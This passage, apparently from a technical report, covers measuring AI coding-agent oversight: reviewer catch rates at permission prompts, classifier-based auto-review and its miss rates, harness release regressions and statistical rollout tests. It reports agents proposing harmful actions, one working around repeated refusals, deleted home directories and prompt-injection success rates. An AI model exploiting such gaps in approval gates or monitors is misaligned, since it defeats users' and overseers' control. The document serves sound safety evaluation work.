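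The second premise fails if reviewers approve everything, because c is then zero and the record already describes the agent alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the related point that where approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy states.

Completion rates also depend on people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). A task completed after such help counts as a success, though the agent might have failed without it.

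### What a log of refusals reveals

If the harness logs every refusal, an operator may be able to recover the agent's own error rate by adding the harmful proposals that reviewers refused to the harm that still occurred. In the first example, reviewers refuse a harmful proposal in 1.8% of tasks and harm occurs in another 0.2%, which adds up to the agent's 2%. This works if every counted refusal concerns a harmful action, someone notices all the harm that gets through, and the agent would propose the same actions without an approval gate.

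The estimate is fairly good when reviewers are attentive, because they refuse most harmful proposals. If they catch only 15%, they refuse harmful proposals in just 0.3% of tasks. The harmful proposals they miss, in another 1.7% of tasks, enter the estimate only if someone notices the damage later.

Inattentive approvals are easy to find in incident reports. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the approval was automatic, and in 31 the user approved a prompt that didn't explain what the action would do (some reports involved both). A log would list all of these actions as approved. Among reports that showed whether the user was aware of the harm, 10% of users noticed it late and 8% never noticed it. The true shares are probably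 higher, since people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

Counting refusals as errors can overstate an agent's error rate, because people also refuse harmless actions they don't want. Claude Code lets a user edit a proposed plan before approving it, so a log that keeps only the final version can understate the error rate by leaving out mistakes the user corrected.

The gate can also change what the agent does. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the classifier-based auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Those questions give people a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a harmful action. A refusal, like a filter's block, affects what the agent tries next. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and then saw the agent continue with another approach.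 The log would record several refusals for what may be one mistake, but not what would have happened after an approval.

Users also adapt as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. If people watch an ungated agent more closely, removing the gate would cause less harm than the formula predicts, though an interruption may come after the damaging command has run.

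### How often people catch a harmful request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are for safe commands. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Measuring how often people catch harmful requests requires test requests that are known to be harmful.

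Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Some violations could not be seen in the request itself. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it filled that file with data the user had said not to share.

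In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review finished work. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug the supplied checks didn't detect.

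| Study | Reviewers | How common the bad items were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A third of tasks had a hidden bug | 39.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-programmers | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
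| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | Half of requests | 75.8% |

The worked example's 90% catch rate looks optimistic beside these figures. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results vary so much, but people may well be more alert when a third or more of the items are bad. Anthropic's test is closer to ordinary use in its share of bad items, but its testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers guarding their own files may do better. At a catch rate of 13.6%, an agent that proposes something harmful in 2% of tasks would have a recorded harm rate of 1.73%, and removing the gate would raise it only to 2%.

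The catch rate can also fall over time. In Anthropic's experiment, it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for agent-written changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer inline comments. Their approval of human-written changes fell, so they hadn't become more lenient in general. Better code from the agents could explain part of the rise.

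A visible failure may restore reviewers' attention only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Reviewers' confidence can't replace a measured catch rate, because programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the bug.

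Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information. They approved 24.2% when shown a summary of consequences, compared with 55.0% when shown an ordinary prompt. If 2% of proposals were harmful, that would cut approved harmful proposals from 1.1% to about 0.5% of all proposals. Showing the exact arguments of the tool call lowered approval of unsafe requests to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The summary contained the same facts as that log, and its further advantage could be due to chance. With the summary, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. Faster review isn't always safer. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped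 people find errors sooner also raised their false confidence.

### Recording approvals without waiting for them

An operator can measure the agent's error rate separately from its reviewers' catch rate by running a shadow trial. The agent works in a sandbox and carries out each action immediately, while a reviewer sees the usual prompt and records a decision that has no effect. The share of tasks that end in harm estimates the error rate a, and the share of harmful actions that the reviewer would have refused estimates the catch rate c.

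Many gates show reviewers only some actions, so the trial should also measure s, the share of harmful proposals that reach a reviewer at all. The harm rate becomes

h = a(1 − sc).

Harmful actions are rare, so c is hard to estimate precisely. If 1,000 tasks produce 20 harmful actions that all reach a reviewer, and the reviewer would have refused 18, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 68% to 99%. Even if a is exactly 2%, harm behind the gate could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.6%. Reviewers who know that their decisions have no effect may also pay less attention. To avoid both problems, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that the operator plant wrong proposals at the real gate and block them before they take effect. The operator can plant as many as it likes to measure c, but still needs the sandbox runs to measure a.

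### Four changes to the gate

| Change | Quantity it mainly alters | Comparison in a shadow trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | s falls, and c may rise | Harmful actions that the old and new rules would send to a reviewer |
| Different reviewers | c | Both groups' decisions on the same recorded requests |
| Batch approval | s and c | Harmful actions visible in the approved plan, and those that appear later |
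| A classifier replaces the person | s and c, and sometimes a | The classifier's and people's decisions on the same requests |

If reviewers who see every action catch 50% of the harmful ones, and a rule then shows them only 80% of the harmful ones, they must catch 62.5% of those to keep harm at the same level. Yan found no gain from showing people fewer prompts, though the fall in attention after 50 prompts suggests that shorter review sessions could help. When a model screened the actions first, prompts fell from 18 to 10 and still included all seven overreaching actions, but people blocked 53.9% of these, compared with 59.6% when every action needed their approval.

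Yan also tested standing rules, in which users decided in advance whether the assistant could spend, send, delete or read private data. Users blocked only 39.6% of overreach this way. They mostly set the rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Users of real products often turn off prompts without the operator's involvement. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, so an operator who assumes a person approved every logged action may be wrong about a large share of them.

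An agent's measured harm rate can depend on who reviews its proposals. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of hidden bugs and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%. If an agent proposed something harmful in 2% of tasks and reviewers stopped those proposals at the same rates, harm would occur in 1.67% of tasks with beginners and 0.86% with advanced programmers. The groups had only six and seven people, so the true gap could be much smaller. The mix of reviewers can also change without any decision by the operator, as when Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

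Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This gap could arise even if they read plans no more carefully, because a plan covers many actions. If users objected to each action independently 3% of the time, they would reject a 16-action plan 1 − 0.97^16 = 39% of the time. Many rejections probably also concern the approach, not any danger. Approving a plan can reduce later review too, because one of the options on the approval screen starts the work in auto mode. A harmful step that wasn't in the plan then reaches a person only if the classifier stops it.

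People can also review an agent's changes as a batch after the work is done, if the changes are still reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents found and undid the damage themselves in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The file system can't undo effects outside it, such as a sent email or a leaked password.

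In Anthropic's original design for auto mode, a classifier takes the place of a person in reviewing actions such as shell commands. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder skip review. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reasons about them. The second check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

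The 17% comes from 52 real actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed can't be in that set, and refusal logs have the same gap.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which, as Willison points out, still leaves 11%. It stopped 800 that people had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Its performance also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that left the permitted scope or risk unclear, and 81.0% of unsafe actions got through. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, mostly because they were edits to project files. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review. Anthropic has since given it more context, so the current version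 may do better.

If 2% of proposed actions are harmful, the harmful actions that get past the classifier make up 0.22% of all proposals at an 11% miss rate and 1.62% at an 81% miss rate. The classifier could therefore be much safer than a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, or more dangerous than one who catches 90%. Anthropic describes replacing human approval with the classifier as arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully.

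OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, examines only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In a sample of 10,000 actions reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The reviewing model denied seven of these, and the agent found a safer route for four, so only three stopped for the user. The model caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It also approved 99.1% of sampled requests that users had approved, but users may have approved harmful requests too, so this figure can't show how many the model misses.

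OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The agent's formal permissions do stay the same, but swapping the reviewer changes c and therefore the harm rate. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks hidden in content that the agent read succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The recent Claude models averaged 0.09% with no approvals and had no successful attacks in auto mode, so for them there were almost no successful attacks for the gate to prevent.

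Comparisons from real use are harder to interpret. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each. Both figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ because the two modes trigger flags for different reasons.

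## How quality moves across successive harness releases

An operator can plan a change of reviewer, but most changes to an agent come through the vendor's updates. These are frequent, and a single update can change the prompts, tools, context rules and approval defaults together.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 a week, Codex 12.4, Gemini CLI 10.3, Qwen Code 10.0 and OpenHands CLI 1.5. Two conventional developer tools, the editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program, averaged 0.8 and 0.6. The harness releases were much smaller, at 7 to 14 commits (saved code changes) each, compared with 421 for VS Code. The counts apparently include nightly and pre-release builds. Only about 43 of Qwen Code's 288 releases over about 29 weeks were stable, but a user who installed only those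 still got a new version roughly every five days.

### Thirty-five releases with one model

To measure how these updates affect an agent, Ben Sghaier and colleagues changed only the harness. They connected 35 stable releases of Qwen Code, from v0.0.10 to v0.10.3, to the same copy of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B on their own server, so no provider could alter the model partway through. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

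The share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% across releases and ranged from 23% to 39%. It showed no significant upward trend (p = 0.23), and one of the earliest versions, v0.0.14, scored highest. Token use clearly rose, from about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, a 71% increase that Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe as nearly double.

They attribute the increase to an 8% longer opening prompt and 18% more turns per task. Because the harness resends the whole history on every turn, the total history sent grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so 18% more turns adds about 39%. These two changes therefore explain perhaps half of the 71% increase. Longer tool outputs or a few very long runs may explain the rest.

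The clearest case is v0.1.5, which came out one day after v0.1.4. Both versions solved 26% of tasks, but v0.1.5 used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task, up from 7.3. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. An operator paying by the token would have paid about 50% more for each solved task.

The updates may have been useful despite the flat pass rate. Some added features that a bug-fixing benchmark doesn't measure, such as support for more languages. A gain of a few points could also have been too small for the test to detect, and the extra turns may have pushed more attempts past the ten-minute limit. The same releases might affect a stronger model differently.

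### Seven points on 50 tasks

Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the largest improvement between neighboring releases came with v0.5.1, from 27% to 34%. That release included a five-line change to the default sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word, and they suggest that this may have improved the model's reasoning. This is plausible because sampling affects everything the model writes, but the release also changed the format of tool definitions, and the rise could be noise.

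Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, or about six of the 50. At that rate, the gap between two equally good releases, each averaged over two runs, has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A seven-point rise is two standard deviations, which would be borderline evidence from a single comparison, but this rise is the largest of 34. If all the releases were equally good, there would still be about an even chance of at least one rise that big. Running v0.5.0 many times with only those five lines changed would show whether those lines caused the rise.

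The paper also gives conflicting figures for some releases. It puts v0.5.0 at 27% in one place and 32.5% in another, and the token increase in v0.1.5 at both 52% and 139%. Some releases probably did differ in quality, though it is hard to tell which. If all 35 were equally good, their scores would typically spread over about 10 points by chance, and the actual spread was 16.

### Which components looked risky

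Ben Sghaier and colleagues also sorted the changed files into ten components and looked for links between changes to each component and the results, adjusting for the size of the release. They rate context management and the model connection (the code that formats requests to the model and reads its replies) as high-risk, and security and extensions as low-risk.

The high ratings make sense because both components determine the model's input, but the statistics behind the ranking are weak. The paper describes its p-values as corrected for multiple testing, but they match the uncorrected values for correlations of that size across 35 releases. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes allow up to 270 correlations in each of two analyses. Chance alone would make about 13 of every 270 look significant, and the two analyses found five and six significant correlations. The ranking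 is only a reasonable guess about where to test first.

Even a solid ranking of this kind would not show which changes could cause harm. The three outcomes measured were tasks solved, tokens and tool calls, and the "low risk" label for security changes is based on the last two. The security component contains the sandbox and the rules for which actions need approval, and the extensions component contains plugins and outside tool servers, which can give an agent new powers. A release that let the agent delete files without asking could leave all three outcomes unchanged, or improve them by saving turns.

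In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, mostly in Codex with full access and no sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. An agent could make the same mistake in a benchmark's disposable container and still pass the task.

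### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

Ben Sghaier and colleagues left out Claude Code because its source is closed. Evidence of the tool's best-documented decline comes from Anthropic's own postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces weeks of complaints to three changes.

| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
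| Bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in sessions resumed after an hour idle |
| Word limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product. Most users kept the new default, but enough complained that Anthropic went back to high.

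The second change was intended to make idle sessions faster and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so that on each turn the model can see why it made its earlier edits. After an hour without activity, the server discards its processed copy of the history and has to process it again when the session resumes. Anthropic meant to drop the old reasoning once, at that point, but the harness dropped it on every later turn, even partway through a series of tool calls. The agent continued with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Each deletion also forced the server to process the history again, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

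The word limit restricted the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss in quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because the drop appeared in both models, it is less likely to be a chance result from running several tests.

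Anthropic gives no such figure for the other two changes, so the total loss is unknown. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. His measure combined defects, security issues and completion rates, so it can't be compared with the 3%.

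### Why reviews, tests and internal use missed the faults

The caching bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

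Idle sessions may be common among heavy users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new sessions. A test suite of short, fresh tasks would never include an idle session.

With the other two changes, the harness sent "medium" and the word limit exactly as its developers intended, so a conventional software test would have found no bug. Only measuring the agent's work could have revealed the loss of quality, and Anthropic's first set of measurements was too narrow. Many of its staff were also using a different build from the public one.

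Qwen Code had the same gap. None of its more than 300 automated tests runs the agent on representative coding tasks or sets a limit on tokens. Every change to which Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced a regression had passed all the checks.

Conventional tests of harnesses often check even the code poorly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used agents. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines in that code. The tests caught 33.6% of the small faults the researchers planted there, ranging from under 4% in RD-Agent to 71% in Kimi Code. The researchers then built a tool that writes tests specifically for harnesses. It found 88 previously unknown bugs, but its tests caught only 43 of 250 known historical ones, so better software tests would help but still miss many bugs.

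*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found few tests of hostile input, safety boundaries or failures that span several tool calls. In 152 of the projects, an agent could do similar things by more than one route, such as a shell command and a file tool, and a control on one route might not cover the other. A release that adds a route could therefore weaken a safeguard even if the safeguard's own code and tests stay the same.

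Reviewers may also know less about the code than they used to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that, according to Anthropic, nobody has a complete picture of it in mind. Automated review can make up for some of this. When Anthropic reran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug once it had access to the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

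### Why it looked as if the model had got worse

Only the first two Claude Code changes overlapped, from March 26 to April 7, and the three affected different people at different times. Someone who had set the effort to high and never returned to an idle session would have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who kept the default and often resumed old sessions had one problem from March 4 and possibly a second from March 26. The second might have continued after the effort level was restored on April 7, making the restoration look like a failed fix. None of the three changes was active from April 10 to April 16. A monthly success rate for March or April would have averaged several configurations.

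Across all users, this looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. According to Nolan, the company's early replies implied that nothing was wrong, and some customers canceled their subscriptions.

LeadDev reports that users blamed the model, saying it had become worse at following instructions and more prone to shortcuts. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that people in public forums for other coding agents also usually blame the model when they report a decline after an update. The mistake is understandable because users can see the model's name on the screen but not the prompt or context rules.

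Careful users could narrow down the cause but not establish it. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 of her session files. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that she found the agent reasoning less deeply and editing files first instead of reading them first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that a recent display setting kept the reasoning out of locally stored logs without reducing it. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may therefore reflect a change in logging. The shift toward editing is better evidence because the logs still recorded tool calls.

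Complaints about quality aren't always caused by a faulty release. OpenAI investigated similar reports about Codex in October 2025, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes several small causes and no large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell with each compaction, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, which can partly explain why an agent seems to decline. OpenAI tested every Codex version from 0.40 onward and found no loss in performance. An improved editing tool in version 0.45 cut token use by about 10% at equal performance, so token use doesn't have to grow with each release.

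## Regression tests and staged rollouts for harness changes

OpenAI could check whether its updates had caused the Codex complaints because it could still run the old versions. Regression testing means comparing the old and new versions before a release to look for things that worked before the change and fail after it. No test suite covers everything users do, so many teams then use a staged rollout, giving the new version to a growing share of users while they watch for failures and harm.

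### A release in seven steps

1. Freeze both configurations and log every part of each.
2. Rerun the old version instead of reusing its earlier score.
3. Run both versions on the same tasks, several times each, on the same kind of machine and at the same hours.
4. Compare completion, harm, cost and consistency, each against a limit set in advance.
5. Try the new version on copied traffic, where it receives real requests but its actions have no effect.
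6. Release it to a small, randomly chosen share of users and keep the others on the old version for comparison.
7. Widen the release in stages, or roll it back, according to rules written before the first result arrives.

The old version needs to be tested again because its earlier score may no longer hold. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants by video and found that its reliability shifted even between logged updates. They estimate that within about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation grows as large as the largest change they measured across an update. The five-week figure is rough, based on 14 batches of interviews and a few sudden shifts.

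Human graders can also distort a comparison. Two reviewers in that study differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches. The stricter one joined partway through, which flattened the raw scores, although scores adjusted for differences between reviewers rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the same period. The same people should therefore grade both versions, without knowing which is which.

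### Setting the largest acceptable loss first

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data can rule out zero difference. A team about to release an update needs to rule out a serious loss, which calls for a non-inferiority test. The team first chooses a margin M, the largest loss it would accept. If C is the old version's pass rate and T is the new one's, the data must show that

C − T < M.

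*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual method, which is to compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The new version passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% at each end, so this is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions once each on 50 tasks. Four tasks that used to pass now fail, and two that used to fail now pass. McNemar's test finds no significant difference (p = 0.69). The 90% interval for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 4, so the update does not pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. Running fewer tasks makes it harder to show non-inferiority but easier to find no significant difference, so a team that relies on the latter has an incentive to test less.

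Medical researchers have often mistaken a nonsignificant difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence, 59 of which claimed it because a result was nonsignificant. Agent researchers have begun to separate the two. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a control method on three model families with a 2-point margin. All three met the margin on their observed scores, but the interval for Kimi reached a loss of 5 points, so the paper doesn't count it as non-inferior. *Stateful CARS* (2026) used only 15 τ-bench tasks and a 10-point margin, and four of its six comparisons failed because the intervals were too wide. Two comparisons that used the same Haiku configuration showed 13-point differences from the baseline, one a gain and the other a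 loss.

If the two versions are equally good and a share f of tasks flips between them, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

n = 6.2 × f / M²

tasks, where 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.84)². At a flip rate of 13%, a 5-point margin takes about 320 tasks and a 2-point margin about 2,000. Running 500 tasks four times with each version would do about as well if most flips are rerun noise.

Setting the margin means judging how large a loss matters, and *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says researchers must justify that choice in advance. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 more failures a day. Harm needs its own, far smaller margin, because a 2-point rise from a rate of 0.1% would make harm 21 times as frequent.

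Requiring a release to pass tests of completion, harm, cost and consistency also makes good releases fail more often. If an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Increasing each chance to 95% raises that to 81% but requires more runs.

Losses can also accumulate across releases. If ten releases in a row each lose 2 points, each could pass a comparison with the one before it, but the agent would end up 20 points worse. A team that ships weekly should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older version. Absolute thresholds don't solve this problem. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires at least 80% task success and a 95% pass rate on safety tests, so an agent that fell from 95% to 81% task success would still meet the task success requirement.

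### Making the test suite affordable

Many projects' automated checks for harness code don't include full benchmark runs, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect cost is the reason. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a 10-point drop with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, each check of a 50-scenario suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Smaller tests of single behaviors cost less to run than full benchmarks. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe how they use these tests at Google. One test might check whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague, and another whether it runs the validator after editing a build file. A failed test shows what went wrong, which a lower benchmark score does not. Because single runs are noisy, they recommend tracking pass rates over batches rather than blocking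 a code change because of one run. These tests cover only behaviors that someone thought to check, and an agent can take every expected step and still give a wrong answer, so Mullen and Gunderman use them alongside full benchmarks.

Past failures are another source of tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of core tasks and known failures, which the team reruns whenever the model, the prompts or the document search changes. For an agent, changes to tools, context rules and approvals should also trigger a rerun. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), teams turn each production failure into a permanent test case. They count a case as passed only if three to five attempts all succeed, and they report results for each scenario separately.

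Such a rule should compare the new version with the old one, because an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every case will fail at least one of five attempts on about 10% of cases even when nothing is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing for reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults can create a false sense of security. Keeping some tasks hidden from the people who tune the harness reduces that risk.

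Choosing tasks well can save more than running fewer of them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the variation in scores on 22 benchmarks into signal and noise, and defined reliability as

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

The sources of noise depend on what is being ranked. When models are ranked across harnesses, the testers' choice of harnesses adds noise that more tasks can't remove, and even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the ranking's reliability by at most 0.097. When complete configurations are ranked, which is closer to a release decision, every noise term shrinks as tasks are added, and reliability was already 0.94 to 0.99.

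Those high values don't apply to neighboring releases, because leaderboards compare systems that differ much more. If a set of releases had a tenth of the spread in true scores and the same noise, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 on the leaderboard would have a reliability of only 0.16 for ranking those releases.

Hardy and colleagues also project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of model rankings across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75. They project that careful allocation can cut costs by up to 83%. These projections are about comparing models rather than releases, but they support using a suite with a few tasks from each kind of work the agent does.

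### Copied traffic

Real requests include things nobody thought to put in a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays recent conversations, removing the old model's last response and having a candidate model write a new one. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behavior this way and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were far larger.

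A team could test a new harness in the same way, but it would need stand-ins for the agent's tools so that a copied refund request doesn't pay anyone twice. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using the original run, a copy of the code repository and a database of past tool responses. A classifier could then barely distinguish simulated runs from real ones. Microsoft (2026) describes a simpler method for developers, where a proxy returns a prepared response in place of the real server's. This gives repeatable results, but only for requests that have a prepared response.

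OpenAI's method can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it regenerates only one response per conversation. Regenerating only one response is the bigger problem for harness changes, because the earlier turns still come from the old prompts, tools and context rules. The method could therefore miss a context bug that builds up over 50 turns.

### How many tasks a rollout needs

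In a live rollout the two versions handle different users' tasks, so the team compares two separate groups. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of tasks per group is about

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The table applies this to an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day, with an equally large comparison group.

| Change to detect | Tasks per group | Days at a 1% rollout | Days at a 10% rollout |
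|---|---|---|---|
| Completion falls from 95% to 90% | 340 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Completion falls from 95% to 93% | 1,740 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 1% | 830 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Harm rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 18,500 | 185 | 19 |

Using everyone on the old version as the comparison group somewhat reduces the number of tasks required on the new version. At a 1% rollout, it then takes about 1,010 tasks on the new version to detect the 2-point fall in completion and 12,400 to detect the doubling of harm.

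Detecting a doubling of harm this way is slow, and people are harmed in the process. Over 18,500 tasks, the old version would cause about 18 harmful outcomes and the new one 37, so much of the evidence would be harm caused by the update. For serious harm, a team should pause the rollout after a single unexplained case and rely on sandbox tests built to provoke such failures.

### Checking the results every day

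Stopping a rollout at the first significant result increases the risk of a false alarm, because each look at the data is another chance for one. If two versions are identical and a team applies an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, it will see a significant difference at least once about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests allow repeated checking. One of the oldest, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running ratio of how well two hypotheses explain the results. Suppose the old completion rate is known to be 95% and the team wants to detect a fall to 93%. The ratio starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4, and each success multiplies it by 0.93/0.95, or about 0.98. The team rolls back if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80/0.05) and accepts the release if it falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). These limits give about a 5% chance of rolling back a release whose rate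 is still 95% and a 20% chance of accepting one whose rate has fallen to 93%.

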